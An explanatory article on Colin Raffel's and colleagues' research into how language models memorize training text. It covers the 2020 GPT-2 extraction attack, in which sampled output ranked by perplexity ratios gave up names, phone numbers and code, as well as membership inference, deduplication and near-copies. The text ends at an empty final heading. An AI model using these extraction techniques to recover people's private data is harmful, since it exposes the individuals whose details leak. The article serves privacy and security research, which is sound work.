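# Colin Raffel's work on memorization and training-data extraction in language models

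## How a language model can memorize text, and Raffel's part in the research

Colin Raffel is a machine learning researcher who has studied, with several groups of co-authors, how language models store pieces of their training text and reproduce them word for word. According to the Canadian research organization CIFAR's profile *Colin Raffel*, he holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair and teaches at the University of Toronto, where he is an associate professor of computer science. He also works at the AI company Hugging Face as a faculty researcher and at the Vector Institute as an associate research director. Two studies are central to his work on memorization. In 2020, Raffel and eleven co-authors recovered passages of training text, some containing people's names and phone numbers, from OpenAI's model GPT-2. In 2022, he and two colleagues traced most leakage of this kind to text that occurs more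 than once in the training data.

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. A model has memorized a specific piece of its training text if it retains that piece, which it then assigns an unusually high probability. Memorization results from the way developers train these models.

### Predicting the next token

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying the probabilities it gives to each successive token in a text gives the probability of the whole text. In training, software compares each prediction with the token that came next, then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make that token more likely. OpenAI trained GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, "simply to predict the next word in 40GB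 of Internet text", according to OpenAI's *Better language models*.

The software uses the same probabilities to generate new text, in a process called sampling. It draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and feeds the longer text back into the model to draw the next token. A "greedy" variant always takes the most likely token, and another common variant draws only from the few dozen most likely.

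Perplexity measures how unexpected a given text is under a model. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

where p is the probability of each token given the ones before it. Take a text of three tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, their average is 1.39, and the exponential of that is 4: on average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among four tokens at every step. With probabilities of 0.90, 0.98 and 0.99 the perplexity would be 1.05, close to the floor of 1, which means certainty. Over a longer text the difference becomes enormous. Once sampling has reached its first token, a 50-token passage with a perplexity of 4 comes out whole about once in 10³⁰ tries. At 1.05, it comes out about once in eleven.

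Training lowers the loss, which is the sum of the same negative logarithms, and the loss on a text reaches zero only when the model gives every token in it a probability of 1. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) point out in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that the "optimal" solution is therefore to memorize what follows every prefix in the training set. Real models trained on huge datasets do not reach zero loss. Most of their improvement comes from learning regularities that hold across many texts, such as grammar and widely repeated facts, but the objective does not distinguish these from stray details. GPT-2 completes an address on Main Street in San Francisco with 94107, a correct zip code for the city, and few people would object to that. Memorizing a private person's phone number from a single web page lowers the loss in the same way.

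### What an average loss can hide

A model overfits when it predicts its training text much better than new text of the same kind. Developers check for this by holding back some text as a test set and comparing the model's loss on it with the loss on the training text. Around 2020, many researchers took a small difference as a sign that a model had copied almost nothing. As an example of this view, Carlini and colleagues quote the claim that copying from any given work is "likely to be, at most, *de minimis*", a legal term for too little to matter.

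There was good evidence for this belief. Radford, Wu and colleagues, who developed GPT-2, reported in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019) that their models performed similarly on training and test text, and that performance on both improved as the models grew. They concluded that even the largest model still underfit its data. They also measured what share of the eight-word sequences in GPT-2's output occurred in the training set. For most samples it was under 1%, lower than the 2.6% median for real web articles outside the training set. An appendix describes an exception, in which GPT-2 produced the Gettysburg Address, which occurs about 40 times in the corpus, after being given its first sentence and a half.

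Apart from that one speech, these figures describe averages and typical cases, so they don't rule out memorization of a small number of texts. Suppose a model is trained on one million texts of equal length and has a loss of 3.00 per token on fresh text. Its loss is also 3.00 on 999,900 of the training texts, but it has memorized the other 100, where its loss is 0.05 (a perplexity of 1.05). The average training loss is then 2.9997. Nobody would diagnose overfitting from a gap of one part in ten thousand, even though 100 texts could be recovered verbatim.

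GPT-2's actual gap was much wider, at roughly 10% after about 12 epochs, or full passes over the data, according to Carlini and colleagues. With the numbers of the example, a gap of that size would allow for some 100,000 memorized texts. It would not prove that there were any, since a slight improvement on every text would produce the same gap. Telling the two apart requires looking at individual texts rather than the average.

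### Planted secrets

Researchers had already tested smaller models for memorization. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) planted random strings, which they called canaries, in training data and then checked whether the trained models had memorized them. In one experiment, they added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to 5 MB of financial news and trained a model with about 600,000 parameters. They then ranked the billion possible nine-digit numbers by the probability the model assigned to each. The planted number came first, about fifteen times as probable as the runner-up, which differed from it in one digit.

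From the rank they derived a measure of memorization, exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank of the planted one)

A canary ranked first among a billion has an exposure of about 30, while one the model hasn't retained at all typically scores around 1. In a run on a tenth of the news text, exposure reached 3 after just one epoch. In another run, exposure peaked at the epoch with the lowest test loss and rose no further once overfitting began, so the model memorized the canary while it was still learning useful things. Weight decay and dropout, two standard remedies for overfitting, had no clear effect on memorization. Training with differential privacy, which mathematically guarantees that no single training record changes the trained model by much, eliminated it but reduced accuracy somewhat.

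Text that nobody had planted also leaked, on a small scale. The researchers trained separate models on the mail of individual employees of Enron, a company whose e-mails a US regulator had released, and extracted three of the ten credit card and social security numbers they tested. Each of these models saw only a few megabytes of one person's mail, and the search started from the format of the secret. But in Google's Smart Compose, an e-mail completion model trained on over a billion word sequences, even a canary inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10, far too low for recovery. A reader could fairly take that as support for the view that enough data keeps a model from memorizing rare strings. It remained open whether a large model trained on the web would reproduce naturally occurring text for someone who did not know what to look for.

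### Recognizing a text and recovering one

To compute exposure, the tester must already have the secret. Membership inference, the task of deciding whether a given text was in a model's training data, also requires the tester to have the text. Reza Shokri and colleagues introduced it in 2017. In their method, as *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) describes it, the attacker trains "shadow models" that imitate the target, some with the record in question and some without it, and compares their outputs. Membership inference is harder on language models because they train on more data for fewer epochs, so each text leaves a weaker trace.

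How well membership inference works on language models is still in dispute. In *Pop Quiz Attack*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) turned target texts into multiple-choice questions, tested six models with them and reached an average AUC of 0.873. (AUC is the chance that a text from the training data scores higher than one from outside it; guessing gives 0.5.) In *CheckMIABench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier work had trouble building clean tests. If the texts from inside and outside the training data differ in date or topic, an attack can tell them apart without detecting memorization, so how much a high score means depends on how well the two groups match. Their benchmark avoids this problem by comparing data used before a fixed point in a model's training with data used afterwards, since both come from the same distribution.

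An extraction attack is more demanding than membership inference because the attacker starts without the text and must recover it verbatim by querying the model and picking out the outputs that are copies. Attackers can use membership inference for that last step, to tell copied passages from invented ones among thousands of samples.

### Repeats in web text

Large training sets come mostly from the web, where text is often repeated, and repetition turned out to matter a great deal for memorization. Common Crawl, a public web archive, yields about 20 TB of extracted text a month, much of it menus, error messages and duplicates. For GPT-2, Radford and colleagues at OpenAI instead collected pages linked from the forum site Reddit, keeping links with at least three "karma", a score based on other users' votes. They started with 45 million links and, after removing duplicates and cleaning the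 data, had slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 GB.

OpenAI never released this corpus, but Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen built an open reproduction. According to OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*, they compared documents by their sets of five-word sequences and dropped near-copies. This document-level deduplication catches a news story that two sites carry in full, but it misses smaller repeats. Two 1,000-word pages that share a 50-word notice have about 46 five-word sequences in common out of some 1,950, or roughly 2%, so both stay. A string that recurs a hundred times within one page also stays, because it counts only once in the set.

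Raffel's team at Google removed duplicates at a finer level in C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which they built to train their model T5. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, started from the Common Crawl text of April 2019. They dropped lines without closing punctuation, pages of fewer than five sentences and pages not in English, and kept only one copy of any three-sentence span that occurred more than once. About 750 GB remained. Even so, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found a 61-word sentence in C4 that occurred over 60,000 times. A filter on three-sentence spans can miss a repeated sentence if the sentences around it vary.

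### Answering from memory

In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) also used T5 to measure the useful side of memorization. They trained it further on pairs of questions and answers, then tested it "closed-book", with no document to consult, so any correct answer had to come from its parameters. On TriviaQA, a set of questions from quiz websites, the share of exactly matching answers rose with model size, from 29.1% with 220 million parameters to 35.9% with 770 million, 43.4% with 3 billion and 50.1% with 11 billion. Extra training on Wikipedia sentences with names and dates blanked out raised the largest model's score to 60.5%. A related model that had seen only unlabelled text before the same step reached 61.6%.

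That sister model slightly beat the best system that looked up documents on the WebQuestions benchmark (42.8 against 42.4) but trailed it on Natural Questions (35.2 against 41.5). The scoring was also strict, because it required an exact match. When the researchers checked 150 Natural Questions answers that had been marked wrong, only 62% really were. In the rest, the wording differed from the answer key, the key was incomplete, or the question made no sense without a date or source.

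The scores are now out of date, and an 11-billion-parameter model no longer counts as large. But the paper notes a limitation that bears directly on privacy. Training does not guarantee that a model will learn a particular fact, and the researchers had no way to explicitly remove one afterwards. A developer in that position cannot choose to keep presidents' birth dates and leave out someone's home address.

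### Raffel's contributions

Teams wrote these papers, and most of the papers state who did what. Raffel designed the scope of the T5 project, wrote the paper and ran most of the experiments, while Adam Roberts created C4. For the closed-book study, Raffel set the research scope, wrote the paper and ran a few experiments. Noam Shazeer had suggested the test, and Roberts wrote the code and ran most of the experiments.

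According to the GPT-2 study's contribution list, Raffel was one of six people who proposed the research question and framed the threat model (the assumptions about what an attacker can see and do), and one of four who stated the definitions of memorization. He also worked on the figures and text, and advised on language models and machine learning. Others wrote the code that generated the candidate passages, and sorted the results by hand. Raffel was the senior author of *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022), which he wrote with Nikhil Kandpal and Eric Wallace.

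CIFAR also lists him as a runner-up for the 2023 Caspar Bowden Award, a prize for research on privacy technology. According to the PET Symposium's list of winners, the recognized paper was the GPT-2 extraction study, and all twelve authors share the distinction.

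## Extracting training text from GPT-2, 2020–21

### What counted as memorized

Before they could look for training text in GPT-2's output, Carlini and colleagues needed a definition of memorization that an outsider could test. The one they wrote has two steps. First, a string s of N tokens is extractable from a model f if there is some prefix c for which

s = arg max f(s′ | c), taken over all strings s′ of N tokens.

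This means that, for some prompt, s is the model's most likely continuation of that length. When s is long, there are too many possible continuations to compare, so in practice an ordinary sampling method, such as greedy decoding, replaces the arg max.

The second step counts documents. An extractable string s is k-eidetic memorized if

|{x ∈ X : s ⊆ x}| ≤ k,

where X is the training set and each x is one training example, which for GPT-2 means a whole web page. ("Eidetic" memory is photographic memory.) The smaller k is, the more worrying the case. The spelling of a common word occurs on a vast number of pages, and nobody minds if a model retains it. A private phone number that occurs on one page has k = 1.

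The first step of the definition has a flaw, which the researchers acknowledge in a footnote. Many models will repeat a sentence if a user asks them to, so every string has a prompt that makes it "extractable", whether or not it was in the training data. Ruling out literal repetition doesn't help much, because the user can ask for the sentence in lower case instead. The researchers avoided this problem in their experiment by prompting only with short prefixes, but they didn't change the definition.

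### Why GPT-2

GPT-2 was public and its training text came from the public web, so anything the researchers recovered was already public. Because the training corpus was unreleased, they could not design the attack around its contents, even by accident. Their hypothetical attacker can submit prompts and see token probabilities but cannot inspect the model's parameters. The attacker wants to recover any training text, rather than facts about a chosen person. The paper shows one person's details in masked form, with that person's permission.

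### Sampling and ranking

In their first attempt, the researchers drew 200,000 samples of 256 tokens each, starting from only a start marker and choosing among the 40 most likely tokens at every step. They then sorted the samples by perplexity. They found the MIT software licence and the user guidelines of a streaming site among the samples with the lowest perplexity, and the guidelines came up several hundred times. All the memorized text they found this way had probably occurred many times in the training data. Many other low-perplexity samples were not memorized and just repeated one phrase.

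The researchers therefore changed both the sampling and the ranking. They generated three sets of 200,000 samples, the first by the same method as before. For the second, they used a "temperature", a number that divides the model's raw scores before they are converted to probabilities. A high temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely. They lowered it from 10 to 1 over the first 20 tokens, so that a sample could start in an unusual way and then follow a memorized passage without random choices diverting it. For the third set, they prompted GPT-2 with 5 to 10 tokens from web pages in Common Crawl.

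For the ranking they compared GPT-2's perplexity with a second measure of how predictable the text was. Here are two invented samples, with invented numbers, as an illustration:

| | Phrase repeated 64 times | Error log with a random code |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, largest GPT-2 | 1.10 | 1.30 |
| Perplexity, smallest GPT-2 | 1.12 | 12 |
| Size after zlib compression | 240 bits | 4,800 bits |
| Log-perplexity, largest ÷ smallest | 0.84 | 0.11 |
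| Log-perplexity per 1,000 zlib bits | 0.40 | 0.055 |

The repeated phrase has lower perplexity than the log, but this is weak evidence of memorization, because zlib, a standard compression program, shrinks the phrase to almost nothing and the small model predicts it nearly as well as the large one. The log compresses badly and the small model predicts it badly, so the large model's confidence suggests that it memorized the log. The log has the lower value on both ratios, so it ranks as more likely to be memorized.

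The six scores were plain perplexity; its ratios to the smallest GPT-2, a medium-sized GPT-2, zlib, and the perplexity of the same text in lower case; and the lowest perplexity in any stretch of 50 tokens. The last score catches a memorized passage inside otherwise ordinary text.

Pairing the three sets of samples with the six scores gave 18 combinations. From the top 1,000 samples in each, the researchers took 100, favouring the highest ranks and dropping near-copies. One of four authors then searched the web for each candidate and marked it as memorized if a "non-trivial" part matched a page exactly. The researchers also sent all 1,800 candidates to OpenAI, whose staff checked them against the original training data by looking for the same three-word sequences close together.

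### What they found

The researchers identified 604 distinct memorized texts among the 1,800 candidates, or 33.5%. The table gives the number of hits per 100 candidates.

| Score | Start marker only | Temperature | Web prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 9 | 3 | 39 |
| Ratio to smallest GPT-2 | 41 | 42 | 58 |
| Ratio to medium GPT-2 | 38 | 33 | 45 |
| Ratio to zlib | 59 | 46 | 67 |
| Best 50-token stretch | 33 | 28 | 58 |
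| Ratio to lower case | 53 | 22 | 60 |

The cells add up to 734 because some combinations found the same text. Counted candidate by candidate, the hit rate was thus about 41%.

The comparison with zlib had the highest hit rate, 67% with web prompts, but it mostly turned up common text such as headlines and licences. It found only one random-looking string, while the comparisons with the smallest and medium-sized models found 13 and 10. Comparing with a smaller model would therefore be better for finding secrets, despite the lower hit rate.

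News made up the largest group, with 109 texts, followed by log files and error reports with 79. Outside the news, 46 texts contained names of individuals. Contact details appeared in 32 texts, half for businesses and half for private people. Starting from one snippet of source code, the researchers got GPT-2 to reproduce the whole file, continuing for 1,450 lines. Some of the recovered text had since disappeared from the pages it came from. GPT-2 also combined unrelated memorized texts, and one sample attributed a real murder to someone who had nothing to do with it.

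### One document, many exposures

According to the paper's abstract, the attack works even though each of the sequences listed there is in "just *one* document" of the training data. The model may still have seen such a sequence many times, because the definition of k-eidetic memorization counts documents, not occurrences. The paper lists nine random strings with k = 1 that occurred between 10 and 311 times within their one document. GPT-2 also went through its data about 12 times, so 10 occurrences mean some 120 exposures, and 311 mean more than 3,700.

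Ordinary web pages can produce such counts. In an archive of leaked e-mails, each reply quoted the messages before it, so a link sent once could occur tens of times. Carlini (2020) makes the same point about personal data in a Google blog post, *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models*: many of the details came from a single document, but in most of these cases the document repeated them.

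To see how many repeats GPT-2 needed to memorize a link, the researchers used a page that listed links to Reddit discussions, some of them many times. They gave three sizes of GPT-2 the shared beginning of these links, drew 10,000 continuations from each model, and checked which links came out complete. Each link contains a six-character code, which allows about two billion combinations if every character can be any letter or digit, so chance can't explain the complete links.

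In the table of examples, the largest model produced all ten links that occurred 33 times or more and none of the three that occurred 17 or 8 times. The medium-sized model produced four of the ten, and four more when the researchers supplied the six-character code and used a more thorough search. The smallest model produced only the link that occurred 359 times, and only with the same help.

Thirty-three occurrences is not a general threshold, because the test covers one page and one format, and the researchers recovered another string that occurred only ten times. The comparison of model sizes is even less reliable. According to the paper, the largest model memorized over 18 times as much as the smallest, but Carlini gives the figure as 10 times in the blog post. The table shows ten links for the largest model and one half-mark for the smallest, for a link it produced with help. The ratio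 is 10 if the half-mark counts as a full success and 20 if it counts as half. Neither matches the paper's 18, though the table lists only a subset of the links. Since the ratio depends so much on how one link is scored, it is weak evidence for any exact factor, but the largest model clearly retained much more than the smallest.

### How much the study missed

The 604 texts came from 600,000 samples, and the authors conclude that at least 0.1% of the samples contain memorized text. They call this an extremely loose lower bound. It is loose because they inspected only 1,800 samples, or 0.3% of the total, and counted each distinct text once, however many samples contained it. In the first attempt, the streaming site's guidelines alone had appeared in several hundred samples. However, the bound assumes that all 604 texts were memorized, and OpenAI's check could produce false positives.

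Their other reason is that small changes in the prompt had large effects. Given "3.14159", GPT-2 correctly produced the first 25 digits of π under greedy decoding. Given "pi is 3.14159", it produced 799 correct digits, and 824 when the prompt also mentioned the number e. GPT-2 didn't reliably reproduce any of the 273 texts found with web prompts when given the same short prompt, but it reproduced nearly all of them when given everything that preceded the memorized part. Presumably it had memorized other texts for which the researchers never found a good prompt.

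Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, replaced the web searches with software. They generated a billion tokens from GPT-2, using five-token prompts from Wikipedia, and compared the output with 9 TB of public web text. About 0.135% of the tokens belonged to copied runs of at least 50 tokens. They counted 165,628 distinct copied strings of 50 tokens and estimated that further sampling would bring the total to at least 692,314. These counts are not directly comparable with the earlier 604, because a copied passage of 256 tokens can contain 207 overlapping 50-token strings. Even so, they support the paper's explanation that the earlier count was low because checking by hand limited how much could be confirmed, although the attack was already producing plenty of training text.

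Nasr and colleagues also compared two ways of finding memorized text in GPT-Neo, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The model could complete 5,010 passages from a sample of its training data when given the text that came before them. Only 1,799 of these also appeared in several hundred billion tokens of output from unrelated prompts. Another 618 appeared only in that output, so neither method finds everything. The same team recovered more than 10,000 distinct training passages from ChatGPT.

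### Memorized or merely predictable?

All these counts treat a reproduced text as a memorized one. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, object that a model may complete a text because the text is predictable. For example, a model that has learned to add can give the right sum without having seen it before. They trained models on deduplicated 64-token pieces of web text, then gave them the first half of each piece and asked for the second. Models trained on very small sets completed every piece. As the training sets grew, the completion rate fell, then levelled off above zero, at almost exactly the rate for text the models had never seen. They conclude that with enough deduplicated data, all successful extraction is due to generalization.

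This is a serious objection to counting raw matches, but it applies only weakly to the GPT-2 study. The random strings in that study occurred at least ten times each, whereas Morris and colleagues took care to remove repeats. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) also dispute Morris and colleagues' conclusion in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, arguing that near-copies of the training text remained in the supposedly unseen text. If so, some completions of that text were memorized too.

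Cooper and colleagues accept that predictability needs measuring, and they propose a matched comparison. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of an open model, OLMo 2 32B, and 5,000 from entries dated after its training data ended. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether it continued the passage word for word. For 10-token continuations, it did so for 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the others. The non-training rate was therefore about 24% of the training rate, and a study that looked only at training text would have attributed the whole 7.54% to memorization. For 50-token continuations, the rates were 0.74% and 0.02%. The 0.02% was a single match, in a passage that turned out to contain older text.

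The comparison becomes a formal test when the probability of a continuation serves as its score. For a passage s and N control passages from outside the training data,

p(s) = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as s) / (N + 1).

A low p(s) means that very few unseen passages score as high. With 5,000 controls and a tolerated false-positive rate of 0.1%, a passage has to beat the fifth-highest control. A 10-token continuation needed a probability above 0.95 to do so, since many short endings are easy to guess, while a 50-token continuation needed only about nine in a million. The model reproduced the longer continuations in full less often, but they gave better evidence of memorization. After subtracting the expected false positives, the researchers found memorization in 1.06% of the 10-token cases and 2.64% of the 50-token cases.

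The matched comparison also solves the "repeat after me" problem. When the researchers asked an instruction-tuned version of the model to repeat passages, it succeeded on 70.1% of the training passages and 70.6% of the others. Because the rates are so close, the result doesn't support a claim of memorization, and there is no need to ban long prompts. Under the researchers' revised definition, a text is extractably memorized if it passes the matched comparison and a fixed procedure is nearly certain to produce it within a realistic number of attempts.

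The 2020 web searches had no fixed minimum length for a match and no control passages, though the comparisons with zlib and smaller models were a rough substitute. How much this affects the GPT-2 results depends on the kind of text. Ten of the 604 texts were lists of numbers or dates, and a model may be able to continue some of those without having memorized them.

This objection does not weaken the evidence that GPT-2 memorized long random strings. The researchers found 21 number sequences with an estimated 50 bits of randomness or more, or at least 10¹⁵ possibilities each. With one guess in each of 600,000 samples, the chance of hitting a given sequence would be about one in two billion, so a control string from the same random source would almost never appear in the output.

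### Total memorization and the role of the prompt

Morris and colleagues also estimated how much a model can memorize in total. They trained small GPT-style models on random strings, which offer nothing to generalize from, and found that storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that rate holds for the largest GPT-2, the model could store about 0.7 GB, compared with 40 GB of training text. This comparison is rough because text compresses well and the random-string models had at most 20 million parameters, but the estimate still makes it implausible that GPT-2 retained most of its corpus word for word.

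Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, cite estimates that models retain from 0.1% to 10% of their training sequences. The 0.1% figure from the GPT-2 study matches the lower end only by coincidence, because it is a share of the model's output.

Much memorized text would also never come out in practice. Cooper and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on *The Da Vinci Code*, using a newer novel by the same author as the control. By their test, the model had memorized 68.5% of the book, but only 12.3% consisted of passages with a 95% chance of coming out verbatim within 100,000 attempts.

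Text placed before a prompt also affects extraction, though less for strongly memorized passages. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) gave three models the openings of 50,000 passages of web text and measured how likely each model was to produce the next 32 tokens. They presented each opening on its own, after a related document, and after an unrelated one. Many passages stayed extractable in all three conditions, and more did so when the opening was 128 tokens long than when it was 32. Adding a document made some passages extractable, but it more often made extractable passages unextractable.

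Nearly all the changes involved passages close to the threshold, which Satvaty and colleagues set at a log-probability of −16, or about one success in nine million attempts. That is far too rare to count as extractable with the 100,000 attempts that Cooper and colleagues allowed for the novel.

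## Repeated text as the main cause of leakage, 2022

The random strings that GPT-2 reproduced from single web pages had each occurred at least ten times on their page. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel asked how much of the GPT-2 attack's overall success comes from passages that repeat in the training data. They studied the attack's two stages, sampling and scoring, separately, then compared a model trained on data with many repeats to one trained on a deduplicated version.

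### Counting copies

The researchers first had to find each sequence's duplicate count, the number of times it occurs word for word in the training data. They worked with OpenWebText, the 39 GB reproduction of GPT-2's corpus, and C4, which is about twenty times larger. Comparing every passage with every other would take far too long at this scale, so they adapted a suffix-array method from Lee and colleagues.

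A suffix array lists every starting position in a text, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there. For the word "banana", the sorted entries are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". The two entries that begin with "ana" are next to each other. Copies of a repeated paragraph in a large corpus also end up next to each other, so software can find all repeats in one pass through the list. The researchers matched model output to training data by going through the sorted lists of both texts side by side.

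Despite their makers' earlier cleaning, both datasets still contained millions of sequences with ten or more copies, and a few with tens of thousands.

The models had between 117 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Two came from Stanford's Mistral project, and Lee and colleagues supplied the two trained on C4. The researchers sampled from the models without prompting them with training data, and counted how often 100-character training sequences appeared in the output. They then scaled the counts to an output the size of the training set. On that scale, a model that had memorized its data perfectly would produce a sequence ten times if the training set contained ten copies of it.

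### Ten copies, a thousand times the output

All the models fell far short of perfect memorization, especially for sequences with few copies. But the regeneration rate (how often a model produces a given training sequence) rose much faster than the number of copies. On average, the models generated a sequence with ten copies about 1,000 times as often as a sequence that occurred once, so the rate grew roughly as the cube of the number of copies over that range.

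The curve had nearly the same shape when the researchers counted longer or shorter sequences. The 345-million-parameter Mistral model regenerated more sequences than the 117-million-parameter one at every duplicate count, despite nearly identical training. Sampling methods that favour likely tokens also produced more copies. Training for twice as many epochs roughly tripled the regeneration rate, whatever the duplicate count.

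That last result does not fit easily with the cubic relationship. Doubling the epochs and doubling the copies both double the number of times a model sees a sequence, but doubling the epochs triples the rate, while doubling the copies multiplies it by eight. Extra epochs also repeat all the other text, which may account for some of the gap. Another likely reason is that heavily copied text tends to be a different kind of text. Licences and page menus are easier to predict than a paragraph from someone's blog, and a comparison across duplicate counts does not separate this from the effect of repetition. The cubic relationship therefore describes web text as the researchers found it, and adding nine copies of a particular letter to a training set might have a smaller effect than it predicts.

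### Telling copies from inventions

For the second stage, the researchers tested three scores from the GPT-2 study: the comparisons with a smaller reference model, zlib, and the same text in lower case. They took sequences that the 345-million-parameter model had copied from its training data, grouped them by duplicate count, and mixed them with 25,000 generated sequences that were not in the data. The AUC was as high as 0.90 for heavily repeated sequences, but all three scores did little better than guessing for sequences that occurred once.

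An attacker also has to keep false alarms rare, because only about one in 1,000 of the generated 100-character spans was a copy. The researchers therefore set the threshold so that a score wrongly flagged 0.1% of the novel text. At that threshold, the best score, which used the comparison with the reference model, detected up to 60% of heavily repeated sequences but only 10% of those that occurred once.

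Suppose 1,000 of a million generated spans are copies. The score wrongly flags about 999 of the others. If all the copies are of heavily repeated text, it also flags 600 of the copies, so about 38% of the flagged spans are real copies. If the copied text occurs only once, the score flags just 100 of the copies and the share drops to about 9%, which means an attacker would have to check about eleven flagged spans for each real copy.

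Still, 10% is a hundred times what guessing would catch at this threshold. The score detects a small minority of single-occurrence sequences but misses most of them, which is why the AUC is close to chance.

### Training without the repeats

So far the evidence was a correlation. The two C4 models allowed a direct test, because Lee and colleagues had trained one on the original C4 and the other on a version with exact repeats of 50 tokens or more removed. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel generated a million 256-token samples from each model. This time they counted 400-character sequences, to exclude repeats too short to have been removed.

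| | Trained on C4 | Trained on deduplicated C4 |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct training sequences generated | 1,427,212 | 68,090 |
| AUC, ratio to reference model | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| AUC, ratio to zlib | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| AUC, ratio to lower case | 0.86 | 0.68 |

The model trained without repeated text produced about 21 times fewer training sequences, a 95% reduction. This is the best evidence for the paper's main claim, since the models differed chiefly in whether their data contained repeats. Lee and colleagues had earlier found a roughly tenfold difference in memorized tokens, according to *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, a survey by Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025).

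Deduplication weakened two of the scores but had almost no effect on the comparison with a reference model. The researchers suspect that the few texts the deduplicated model still reproduced were easier to recognize because they were unusual in some way. They also suggest that comparing two models comes closer to measuring what one of them learned from a particular text, which depends less on repetition. A deduplicated model leaks much less, but an attacker can still recognize much of what does leak.

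### When the attacker already has the opening

Free sampling shows what training text a model produces without targeted prompts. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured something closer to the worst case by giving a model the opening of a training passage and checking whether its most likely continuation matched the next 50 tokens exactly. Developers can run this test on their own models because they have the training data, which outside attackers often lack.

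Most of the tests used GPT-Neo models, which were trained on an 825 GB text collection called The Pile. The test passages came from a sample that deliberately overrepresented repeated text. The largest model, with 6 billion parameters, completed 33% of the passages after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450. GPT-2, which had different training data, served as a check that this was not just good guessing. Given the same openings, it completed about 6%, against 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

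In this test too, the share of passages a model could complete rose with repetition, by a roughly constant amount each time the number of copies doubled. It was low but not zero for passages with only a few copies.

Carlini and colleagues also tested the models from Lee and colleagues, so the same deduplication can be judged by both methods. For passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original C4, the model trained on data without exact repeats completed 1.2%, compared with 3.6% for the ordinary model. This is a threefold reduction, compared with about twentyfold under free sampling. For passages with more than about 100 copies, deduplication did not help. The researchers' explanation is that no method efficient enough for hundreds of gigabytes catches every duplicate, and that near-copies in particular go undetected.

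### Near-copies

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel counted only exact copies, because someone trying to steal a social security number needs every digit. They acknowledged that recovering a text approximately can also violate privacy, and called detecting approximate duplicates a challenging open problem.

Near-copies also help a model memorize the original, as Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) showed in *Mosaic Memory*. They inserted each of 100 artificial 100-token passages ten times into a public-domain book, then trained an existing 1.3-billion-parameter model on the books. Membership inference reached an AUC of 0.90 with ten exact copies and 0.59 with a single copy. When they kept one original and changed four tokens in each of the other nine copies, the AUC was 0.87, and with 32 tokens changed it was still 0.68. They also found that almost 30% of the duplicated sequences in The Pile have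 at least one near-copy with no more than four changed tokens, so studies that count only exact copies understate how much repetition a model is trained on.

The same researchers later put a number on the effect. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, define the exact-duplicate equivalent of a near-copy as

ρ = (number of exact copies that would give the same AUC) / (number of near-copies).

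A value of 1 means that a near-copy counts as much as an exact copy. In tests on four models, near-copies with 10% of their tokens replaced had values of 0.60 to 0.65, so two of them counted for more than one exact copy. With half the tokens replaced, the values were still 0.13 to 0.19. Paraphrases written by other language models had values of 0.13 to 0.34, with higher values for those that shared more wording with the original. These models retained mostly the wording, and the meaning contributed little.

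The models in those tests were small, and larger ones may behave differently. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, compared how a text and its translation change a model's parameters during training. The two changes had little in common in weak models but grew more similar as models became more capable. This result concerns the training signal, so it does not establish that a strong model would leak a text it had seen only in translation.

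To see how common near-copies are, Shilov and colleagues searched SlimPajama, a dataset of 627 billion tokens whose makers had already removed near-identical documents. They picked 100 sequences that each had about 1,000 exact copies. From a scan of 5% of the data, they estimated that the sequences also had an average of about 4,000 near-copies each within 14 edits. They then simulated the usual deduplication method, which removes any text that shares a run of 50 tokens with the original. About 2,500 near-copies within 20 edits remained. At a ρ of at least 0.3 each, these are equivalent to more than 750 exact copies if their effects add up.

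These are extreme cases, though SlimPajama contains over 700,000 sequences with at least 1,000 copies. Many of the near-copies are also harmless, such as a series of Wikipedia articles on French communes that follow a single template. The study shows convincingly that removing exact repeats leaves a lot of repetition, but it does not show that this repetition often includes private details.

Some developers now also look for near-copies. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes removing identical documents, then near-identical ones, and finally repeated passages, the last with a suffix-array method that tolerates small differences. The pipeline in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares suspected duplicates by the number of edits between them, but it compares only whole documents. Researchers have also adjusted their definitions. When Cooper and colleagues test for memorization, they treat a near-copy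 of a training passage as part of the training data.

### Text that occurs only once

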